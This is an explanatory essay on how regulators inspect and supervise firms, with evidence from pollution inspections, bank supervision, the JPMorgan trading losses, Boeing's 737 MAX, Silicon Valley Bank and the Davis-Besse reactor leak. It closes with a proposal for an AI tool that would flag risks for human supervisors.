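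The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network that ran the project, each chosen plant received at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The Board could not direct these extra visits to the plants it suspected most. Overall, the chosen plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

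In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that extra, randomly assigned factory inspections only slightly increased compliance with pollution limits. They attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. The severity of the penalties probably also limited the effect. A regulator that can close a factory is unlikely to do so for a small excess, so a plant slightly over the limit has little to fear from another visit.

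The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen for them, so it can't show alone how much the choice mattered. To separate the two, the researchers built a model in which the regulator sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction. The results suggest that officials targeted inspections aggressively. Half of the plants would receive less than one visit a year, while those that looked dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model, but the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

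Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Discretion can still help when information is poor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extremely dirty and the regulator can make 200 visits. Random visits would reach about 10 of the 50. If complaints and old records give the regulator a list of 200 suspects that includes 30 of the 50, visiting those suspects would reach three times as many, even though 170 visits would go to other plants. Better measurement would improve the list and make discretion more useful.

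Random inspection did badly in Gujarat, although Varas and colleagues proved that it can be the best policy. In their main model, the regulator gets no signal between inspections that one firm is more suspicious than another, so it can't do better by choosing which firms to inspect. But the plants in Gujarat differed enormously, and officials had some idea which were the worst. A regulator can combine targeting with surprise by visiting suspicious firms more often while leaving every firm with some chance of a visit.

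Random inspections have worked better elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* studied American workplace-safety inspections that the government had assigned at random, and found that they led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. Part of the difference may be that American safety inspectors can fine a firm for an ordinary violation, which gives even a fairly safe workplace a reason to fix what they find.

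The same study estimated that the agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost, by using a statistical model to pick those where a visit would help most. An agency can therefore choose targets well without relying on officials' judgement, and in this case a formula might do better than the existing method. The usual weakness of a formula is that firms may learn what triggers a visit.

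The worst offender is also not always the best plant to inspect. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after a Clean Air Act inspection, with larger cuts in industries where reducing pollution is cheap. An official who knows the industry might therefore visit a moderately dirty plant that can improve quickly instead of a very dirty one that can't.

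Officials can use discretion to protect friends or demand bribes. The Gujarat study shows that, on balance, the Board's own choices sent inspectors to dirtier plants than chance would have, but it does not rule out such abuse. A more corrupt regulator might do worse than chance, in which case a fixed rule would be an improvement.

### When the examiners left

For banks, the most dramatic evidence comes from the 1980s, when an office move cost a regional supervisor most of its supervision staff. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks then supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. One of them, which covered several southern states, had to move its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and many of its staff resigned instead of moving. The trade magazine Bank Director reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision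 department left and that most of the other 11 were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts.

The rules had not changed and were the same in other regions, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares thrifts in the affected region with those elsewhere. The affected thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because the short-staffed office took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

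Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns in similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor, which makes it less likely that the oil boom and bust in Texas caused them. The timing also suggests that supervision mattered. In 1986 the national thrift regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the affected thrifts then stopped taking on additional risk.

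The shift to low-quality capital is the closest this study comes to measuring gaming. A thrift that meets its required ratio, a surrogate for safety, with capital that would absorb few losses is no safer for it. The riskier loans are harder to classify because thrifts may have used some to exploit weaknesses in the rules, while others may have been bad loans that an examiner would have discouraged.

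The region went from ordinary supervision to almost none, so the study shows the value of having examiners at all, not that every bank needs a dedicated team. Many thrifts in the 1980s were also close to insolvency, and their owners could gamble with insured deposits because they had little of their own money left to lose. A healthy bank might have behaved better without supervision.

### Banks that get more attention

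It is harder to tell whether more attention helps at a bank that already has supervisors, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. A simple comparison might therefore find that the most closely supervised banks are the riskiest, even if the supervision makes them safer.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Supervisors in each district give extra attention to its largest banks. If two similar banks each have $20 billion of assets, but one is the third largest in its district and the other is the twelfth largest in a district full of big banks, the first will receive more attention for reasons that have little to do with its own condition. According to a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), a bank in its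 district's top five receives 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than one of similar size outside it.

The banks that supervisors watched more closely had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in banking downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This evidence suggests that supervisors had reduced risks that added little to the banks' profits.

This study comes closer than the thrift study to measuring the value of sustained attention, but hours are an imperfect measure of how well supervisors know a bank. Fifty extra hours might go to a specialist who has followed the bank for years or to newcomers working through a checklist, and the study can't separate the two. The largest bank in a district may also behave more cautiously because it is locally prominent, though Hirtle and colleagues accounted for size, complexity and risk. Economists at the Federal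 Reserve, which has an interest in the answer, wrote both banking studies.

Neither study shows what supervisors learn beyond what is in the bank's public accounts. A 1998 comparison by the economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther gives some idea. They compared how well bank failures were predicted by examiners' ratings and by a statistical model that used only the financial reports banks file every quarter. If examiners had not visited for more than two quarters, the model usually did better than the rating.

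Examiners' knowledge of a bank can go out of date within about six months. This supports continuous monitoring of firms that change quickly, and also the use of inexpensive routine data, which stayed useful between visits. It is weaker evidence about gaming, since a bank can fail without having gamed any rules.

### Does tougher supervision reduce lending?

A supervisor could make banks very safe by stopping them from taking risks, but lending is risky. Tarullo points out that a bank with no risk at all could hold only government debt and would make no loans to households or businesses. Some bank failures are therefore unavoidable if banks are to lend, and a supervisor strict enough to prevent every one would harm borrowers by cutting off their credit.

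There is evidence that stricter supervision reduces lending. In *Estimating Changes in Supervisory Standards and Their Economic Effects*, the economists William Bassett, Seung Jung Lee and Thomas Spiller estimated how strictly American examiners rated banks between 1991 and 2011, after accounting for each bank's condition. Strictness varied little over most of the period, but when it rose, lending was noticeably weaker in the following quarters. Examiners may also become stricter when they expect trouble that would reduce lending anyway, so their strictness may not account for all of the weakness.

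Tougher supervision can also increase some kinds of lending. In 2011 the United States abolished its thrift regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and moved the institutions it oversaw to stricter supervisors. João Granja and Christian Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* that these institutions then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, especially if they had plenty of capital. They suggest that the new supervisors corrected weaknesses in the institutions' management and lending practices.

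Supervisors may affect lending in two ways, which would help reconcile these results. A bank with little capital to spare can respond most quickly to demands for more caution by lending less. But a well-capitalised bank may find more loans worth making if supervisors help it judge borrowers better. In Hirtle and colleagues' study, the banks that received extra attention grew as fast as the others, so closer attention does not necessarily reduce credit.

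## How do firms mislead a supervisor who is always present?

Supervisors who work inside a bank still get most of their information from reports the bank writes. The bank's staff decide what goes into those reports, so they can mislead a supervisor by leaving something out. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades that its resident examiners knew little about. Boeing made the flight-control software on a new airliner much more powerful, and the officials who set pilot training didn't know.

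### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion. The office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a recession. A Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the portfolio's face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

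In January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit for value-at-risk, the measure of daily trading losses, and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for several days. The bank temporarily raised that limit and rushed to approve a new model that the unit had developed. When the model took effect at the end of the month, the unit's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

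Part of the fall was a mistake. The bank's own inquiry found that the model ran on spreadsheets, which staff filled in by hand, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have used their average. Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The correct and incorrect calculations are:

0.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 9.5%

0.2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8%

The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. Nobody has shown that it was deliberate, but even an accidental error could go unchecked because the unit wanted a lower number. If a mistake had doubled the unit's reported risk, someone would probably have checked the spreadsheet within a day.

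The unit's managers received other warnings. Between January and April, the unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times. In late February, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager in the unit dismissed the figure as "garbage".

The traders also changed how they valued their positions. Dealers quote one price for buying a derivative and another for selling it, and the unit had normally used the midpoint. From late January, the traders increasingly chose prices within that range that made their losses look smaller. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when midpoint prices would have shown at least $593 million. Each price was defensible on its own, like the technical choices in the studies of banks' internal models. American prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses but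 dropped the case in 2017.

### What the examiners received

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal supervisor of national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. The bank told them little about the portfolio during 2011, when it grew more than tenfold. In January 2012 the unit told the examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio.

At about the same time, the bank stopped including the unit's results in a regular management report that the examiners received. It had started a separate report for the unit but did not send it to the examiners, who asked for it only in April, after newspapers had written about the trades. The bank had also once temporarily stopped giving them daily profit figures for its investment bank, citing worries about leaks.

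The bank's omissions explain only part of the failure. The examiners received notices of the January breaches and learned that a new model would sharply reduce the reported risk, but did not press the bank about either. They also did not notice that the unit's results had gone missing.

On 13 April JPMorgan's chief financial officer told investors that regulators regularly received information about the positions. On 10 May the bank announced losses of about $2 billion and withdrew the model. It restated the unit's average first-quarter value-at-risk as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had published a month earlier. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank later paid just over $1 billion in penalties to American and British authorities.

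In three months the portfolio tripled in face value while the unit's reported risk halved. A supervisor could have spotted this contradiction without understanding the model. Face value is a poor measure of risk because some positions cancel others out, but such a large divergence would have justified asking to see the trades.

### Boeing employees who represented the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design before airlines can fly it. The agency has long delegated much of this work to manufacturers, partly because it could not easily hire enough engineers who know each aircraft as well as its designers do. As the FAA (2026) explains in an announcement about Boeing, an authorised company can perform certification tasks on the agency's behalf through an independent internal unit that represents the FAA.

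At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in this unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The people in the unit decided on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's work was acceptable, but Boeing paid and promoted them. The House Transportation Committee called this "conflicted representation" and listed it among five main causes of the failures, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

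The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

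Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots from the older 737 without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. A specialist FAA group compared the old and new models and made that decision. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it would operate only far outside normal flight. That November he discovered in a simulator that it also operated at low speed. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the change. Neither the group's 2017 report on training nor the manuals most pilots received mentioned MCAS.

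Other Boeing employees had told other FAA officials, who judged the safety of the aircraft itself, that MCAS now operated at low speed, but the office that needed this information did not have it. A firm that deals with several officials can tell each of them something true and still leave one of them badly misinformed. A dedicated team reduces this risk only if its members compare what they have heard.

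Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) introduced the committee's final report, which blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

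In January 2021 the government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but deferred prosecution under an agreement that required the company to pay $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him too. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. A new settlement in 2025 required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, and that November the judge dismissed the criminal charge at the government's request.

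Congress changed the certification law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA, and their managers may not interfere with employees who represent the agency. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reported that the 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved on 20 October 2026, was the first airliner it certified under the law's full requirements.

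### From paperwork to the factory floor

The law dealt mainly with design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel to repair some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspection of the reinstalled panel. Even an auditor who read every document about the aircraft would not have known the panel had been removed.

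Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that June that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on auditing paperwork. The FAA began putting more inspectors on the factory floor to watch the work and talk to the people doing it. HeraldNet reported a target of 55 additional inspectors at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The FAA had 11 inspectors at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, which had 12,000 employees, and planned to have 13. Even then, there would be only one inspector for about every 920 employees, so the inspectors would still see only a small part of the work.

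The FAA also gained leverage by limiting how many aircraft Boeing could build. In October 2025 it raised the monthly limit for the 737 MAX from 38 to 42 after inspectors reviewed the production lines, as Fortune (2025) reported. Another review came before the next increase, to 47, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026). Boeing wanted to build more aircraft and had to satisfy the inspectors first, so it had a reason to answer their questions quickly.

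At the same time, the FAA started to return some of the work it had taken back from Boeing. Each finished aircraft needs a certificate that it is safe to fly. The FAA had issued these itself for the 737 MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch production. Their tasks included observing critical stages of assembly and looking at trends, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* (2025).

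After eight months, the FAA had seen similar quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again. The trial sensibly compared the two sets of checkers on the same production lines, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that it would regain the work if the results matched, so it had good reason to be careful. The trial is weaker evidence of how Boeing's checkers will behave after several years without a comparison. The FAA could get better evidence by occasionally rechecking aircraft Boeing had already approved, without saying in advance which ones.

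The FAA kept its inspectors in the factories and said they would spend more of their time finding problems earlier in production. In late November 2026 Boeing was opening another 737 line, this one in Everett, and *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that it still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from there. The FAA has again delegated the final check on each aircraft to Boeing's employees, while its inspectors watch more of the earlier work.

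### Messages that nobody kept

Staff can also keep conversations out of the records. American securities firms must keep their employees' business messages so that regulators can read them. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million because staff had used WhatsApp, text messages and personal email for work without keeping copies. Some of the managers responsible for enforcing the rule had broken it too. While this was happening, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked the firm for documents in several investigations, and the firm could not produce the missing messages.

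By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over such messages and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had added more than $1 billion.

These penalties were for missing records, so they don't show how often the messages concealed anything worse. Many employees probably used WhatsApp because their clients did. But at Bank of America, according to the derivatives regulator, the head of one trading desk told traders to delete messages from their phones and to use Signal, an app that can erase messages automatically.

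Fines on this scale make it expensive for a firm to tolerate private messaging and give a supervisor some grounds for suspicion when a busy trading desk has unusually few recorded communications, but they can't stop staff from talking in person.

### Is evasion worse under other kinds of regulation?

Supporters of continuous supervision reply that a firm could hide the same things even more easily from another regulator, because supervisors can demand almost any document and have more staff to study each firm.

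The case for continuous supervision is strong when the alternative is periodic inspection. An inspector visiting JPMorgan with a checklist in February 2012 would have found an approved model and a risk figure within its limit. The FAA learned more about Boeing's factory when it stopped relying on document audits.

Deception works less well against independent measurement. Portable instruments revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions on ordinary roads, without any official having to read the company's engineering files. In China, reported pollution jumped when city officials stopped handling the readings. Where a regulator can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, with equipment the firm doesn't control, a modest instrument may be harder to game than a large team of supervisors.

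Few such instruments exist for banks, but supervisors can do nearly as well by getting figures from someone with a different interest. The other party to a derivative also values it. By April 2012 the banks on the other side of JPMorgan's trades were disputing its valuations by as much as $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank also held some similar derivatives and valued them differently. A supervisor who had compared either set of prices with the unit's would have found the problem without relying on the unit's account.

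Direct access to a firm's data helps for a similar reason. A supervisor who can query the list of trades sees a position whether or not anyone includes it in a report. However, the firm still enters the data. The 2012 trade list would have shown the portfolio's correct size but the wrong value, and a database of Boeing's factory work would have had no entry for the panel job.

### What makes a firm tell the truth

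A firm and its supervisor expect to deal with each other for years, which gives the firm a reason to be honest. Suppose that a bank could save $30 million by hiding a problem, with a 50% chance of discovery. If discovery would bring five years of extra examinations at $20 million a year, the expected cost is

0.5 × 5 × $20 million = $50 million

and the bank does better to report the problem. The calculation is different for a trader with a large hidden loss, who may be fired as soon as it comes out. Hiding it for another month costs the trader little, and the market might recover in the meantime. JPMorgan's senior managers also relied on the unit's false valuations. A supervisor's long relationship with a firm therefore does less to discourage concealment by employees who don't expect to be there much longer.

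Another weakness of threatening a deeper examination is that supervisors must first suspect something. At JPMorgan the clue was a missing set of results, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of reports. Supervisors could keep a list of the reports they expect and ask about any that are missing, much as regulators under the Acid Rain Program assume the worst about a power station's missing readings. This would cost little, and firms could no longer benefit from quietly letting a report lapse.

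Employees who come forward can tell a supervisor where to look. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17% of them, while the SEC exposed 7%. Since 2010, American law has let the SEC pay informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. But a whistleblower has to know that something is wrong. The person who wrote JPMorgan's faulty formula apparently didn't, and an engineer who told one FAA office about MCAS might reasonably have assumed that the other office knew. A resident supervisor has some advantage because an employee can mention a worry in conversation without making a formal accusation.

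### False comfort

Supervisors can also do harm if their presence persuades other people to stop checking. Suppose that lenders, journalists and auditors would together catch half of a firm's serious problems. A supervisor arrives who independently catches 60%. If the others stay as alert as before, the share that somebody catches is

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

If the others relax and catch only 10%, the total is 64%, which is still better than having no supervisor. But a weak supervisor who catches 30% would bring it down to 37%:

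1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%

In this example, a supervisor has to catch at least 44% of the problems to make up for the attention everyone else withdraws. Nobody knows the real figures for any industry, so even if other regulators would see less than a supervisor does, it's unclear whether having one improves matters overall.

JPMorgan encouraged this kind of comfort in April 2012, when it cited regulators' knowledge of its positions to reassure investors. Aviation authorities abroad had likewise relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator reviewed the design itself before allowing the aircraft to fly again.

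## Why do supervisors see a problem and fail to stop it?

Supervisors can know about a firm's problems for years and still not make the firm fix them. Silicon Valley Bank hid little from its supervisors, who had 31 unresolved findings against it when it collapsed in March 2023. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw signs of a dangerous leak but did not recognise them as such. Tarullo expects such failures to recur because of the way American agencies organise supervision. Since 2025, those agencies have been cutting supervision back.

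### Silicon Valley Bank

The bank served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. As money poured into that industry, the bank's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. Federal insurance generally covers only $250,000 per depositor, and many of the bank's customers had far more than that. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the average for American banks.

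The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds with government backing. These were almost certain to repay in full, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose. Tarullo gives their average duration as 6.2 years, which means that a rise of one percentage point would cut their value by about 6.2%. At the end of 2021 the bank had $98 billion of bonds that it intended to hold until they matured, so each percentage point would cost it roughly

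$98 billion × 6.2% ≈ $6 billion

The rules let a bank of its size leave these losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of about $15 billion and had capital ratios well above the minimum. Tarullo cites a calculation that its equity would have been about minus $3 billion if its bonds had been valued at market prices.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank together with California's state regulator, and until 2021 it used a lighter programme for regional banks. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed the bank's move out of that programme by at least three years. The Federal Reserve later found that supervisors spent fewer and fewer hours on the bank from 2017 to 2019, while it grew. In 2020 they cancelled five examinations because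 of the pandemic. A single examiner sometimes had two or three weeks to cover the bank's interest-rate risk, its access to cash and its models. Every year supervisors rated the bank satisfactory overall and its access to cash strong.

Nobody had planned Silicon Valley Bank's move to the large-bank programme. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff in March 2021, chose a leader for the new team in June and was still adding key members in August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Meanwhile, the old team finished its annual review and again rated the bank satisfactory.

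The new team soon disagreed. An examination that began in August 2021 led to six findings about the bank's access to cash, and that autumn the team considered downgrading the bank's rating for management. But the old team had approved of that management only a few months earlier, so officials postponed the ratings by six months to collect more evidence. Supervisors downgraded the bank in August 2022 and then began drafting an informal enforcement agreement with it. Several offices and the state regulator had to review the agreement, and it was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months after the downgrade.

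### The breach that disappeared

In April 2022 the bank found a way to make its interest-rate risk look smaller. It had limits on how much its economic value, the present value of its assets minus the present value of what it owed, could fall if rates rose. The bank had breached those limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

Higher rates reduce the value of a bank's bonds, but they also make cheap deposits more valuable to the bank, especially if customers leave their money there for a long time. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets with a duration of five years and $90 of deposits with a duration of two, so its economic value is $10. If rates rise by one percentage point, it loses

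($100 × 5%) − ($90 × 2%) = $3.20

or 32% of its value. If the bank now assumes that the deposits have a duration of four years, the loss becomes

($100 × 5%) − ($90 × 4%) = $1.40

or 14%. Under a limit of 20% the breach has disappeared, though the bank owns the same bonds and owes the same money to the same people.

After Silicon Valley Bank breached a risk limit, it changed an assumption about deposits in its model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the new assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent, the customers were unusual and rising rates tend to make depositors move their money. The bank was also removing its hedges, contracts that protected it against rising rates, because its managers worried more about rates falling. Supervisors heard about the proposed assumption in January 2022 and recorded no concern. The limit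 was the bank's own, but supervisors rely heavily on a bank's controls, so they had more reason to worry about the altered model than about the original breach.

The bank later did something similar with its cash. It had built a new stress test in response to supervisors' findings, and at the end of August 2022 the test showed that the bank could run about $18 billion short over 30 days. Managers called this an "operational" shortfall, and so did supervisors. In October the bank changed assumptions in the test, which reduced its estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made the change.

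Other Federal Reserve staff had noticed the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from the end of 2021 that mentioned the breach, and another from June 2022 that listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. Yet in their August letter to the bank, supervisors treated its large holdings of safe bonds as reassuring. They had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to make time for governance and liquidity. Of the 31 findings open at the end, more than a dozen concerned technology and data security, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rates.

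On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. California closed it on the morning of 10 March. By May, federal officials put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

In his introduction to the Federal Reserve (2023) review, Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers but conceded that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". More forceful action in 2022 might not have saved the bank, because much of the loss on its bonds had already occurred. Reducing the risk would have cost far less in 2021, when rates were low and the bank still had good ratings.

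Staff told the reviewers that, from about 2018, policymakers had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. In 2021, for example, staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. No formal policy required this caution. The staff had some reason to blame their superiors, because the failure had already embarrassed them. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) also warns that the reviewers worked quickly and with hindsight, though none of them had directly supervised the bank. Tarullo points out that the shortcomings continued under the appointees of both parties.

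### The leak at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the inspectors did not understand what they were seeing. Water containing boric acid leaked through cracked tubes onto the steel lid of the reactor vessel, probably for several years. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found that the acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

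GAO (2004), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at FirstEnergy's reactor had known about acid deposits on the reactor lid and in clogged air monitors. They did not realise that the deposits could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that engineers had seen this kind of corrosion in two cases in 1987, and that a task force concluded the near-accident was preventable. The Commission rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding.

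The Commission then had a chance to find the hole sooner. After cracks appeared at another plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001 or show why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. The Commission drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February, although it had estimated that the risk of an accident was above the level it generally accepted. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the Commission, which explains some of the delay but not why inspectors who had seen the deposits raised no alarm.

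The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the Commission's managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. GAO thought another corroded lid was now unlikely, but that the Commission still had no good way to notice when a plant's safety culture was deteriorating. The Commission replied that looking for early signs of this would draw it into managing the plants.

### Why Tarullo expects more failures

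Tarullo's first explanation is that Congress tells bank supervisors to keep banks safe and sound but has never said how safe. People can therefore say after almost any failure that supervisors should have done more, but beforehand a supervisor has no clear standard to justify imposing a cost on a profitable bank. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements, so its supervisors had to argue that meeting them was not enough.

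It is also hard to tell whether supervisors are doing a good job. A bank that thinks its supervisors are too strict will complain to their superiors or to a member of Congress, but when supervisors are too lenient, nobody outside the bank may know until a recession. Strictness also has little political support in normal times, because most people want credit to be available. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after large losses on those loans.

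Heads of agencies have a similar difficulty with their own staff. They can't know each bank well enough to check a supervisor's judgement, so they issue priorities and check that supervisors have covered them. Over time the priorities become a checklist. Supervisors who work through it can show that they did their jobs, but those who spend a month on some other concern risk a reprimand. If their superiors reject the concern, the bank may also stop taking them seriously. Supervisors have told Tarullo that the penalty for ignoring their superiors' priorities is immediate, while a future bank failure seems unlikely.

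Suppose an unlisted risk has a 2% chance of bringing down the bank while an examiner is responsible for it, and neglecting a listed priority has a 30% chance of earning that examiner a reprimand. For the examiner to benefit from investigating the unlisted risk instead, the bank's failure would have to harm their career more than 15 times as much as the reprimand. A checklist can also lead staff to report too many minor findings, because they want to show that they looked. Supervision can therefore be both petty, as banks complain, and lax, as the public complains.

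The findings at Silicon Valley Bank fit this account but don't prove it. Inexperience or pressure from above would also explain some of the same mistakes, and Tarullo concedes that the published record often doesn't show who raised a concern or who overruled it. His evidence about careers comes from conversations that he calls unscientific. Reviews of failed banks also leave out the banks that supervisors saved, and studies of larger samples suggest that supervision makes banks safer on average.

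In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo accepts that supervision will sometimes fail badly, even under leaders who believe in it, but he thinks it is usually fairly effective. The evidence supports this reasonably well. Three of the 25 or so largest American banks failed within two months in 2023, though one of them, First Republic, might have survived if the other two had not started a panic. Tarullo also rejects replacing supervision with higher capital requirements. They would have to be so high that banks would lend much less, or that lending would move to firms outside the rules.

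### Could AI help?

The reform Tarullo finds most promising is an AI system that would read everything an agency has about its banks, including confidential reports, and flag possible weaknesses. Supervisors would have to investigate each flagged weakness and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Because the system has no career to protect, it would raise concerns even if someone might dismiss them. He admits the idea is speculative and suggests trial runs before agencies rely on it.

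Such a system would probably have been most useful at Davis-Besse, where the agency had the relevant facts but nobody connected them. It could also read far more of a bank's internal reports than a team of 12 can. But at Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve's own analysts had already flagged the unrealised losses and the supervisors did not act, so they might not have acted on a computer's warning either. The written record of decisions would have helped more there, because officials would have had to sign their names to the delay. Agencies could require that record without any AI. An AI system that depends on banks' own reports would also miss whatever those reports leave out.

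### Have the supervisors been captured?

A simpler explanation is regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the firms they oversee. In material capture, they go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them. In cultural capture, supervisors who spend years among bankers and respect them may gradually adopt the bankers' view of what is normal, even if they expect nothing in return.

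The evidence on whether the prospect of a bank job makes supervisors lenient is mixed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should have moved to banks when enforcement was weak, so the finding suggests that banks were hiring people who understood the rules. Tarullo finds this persuasive, and adds that a bank would rather employ a rigorous former supervisor than a compliant one.

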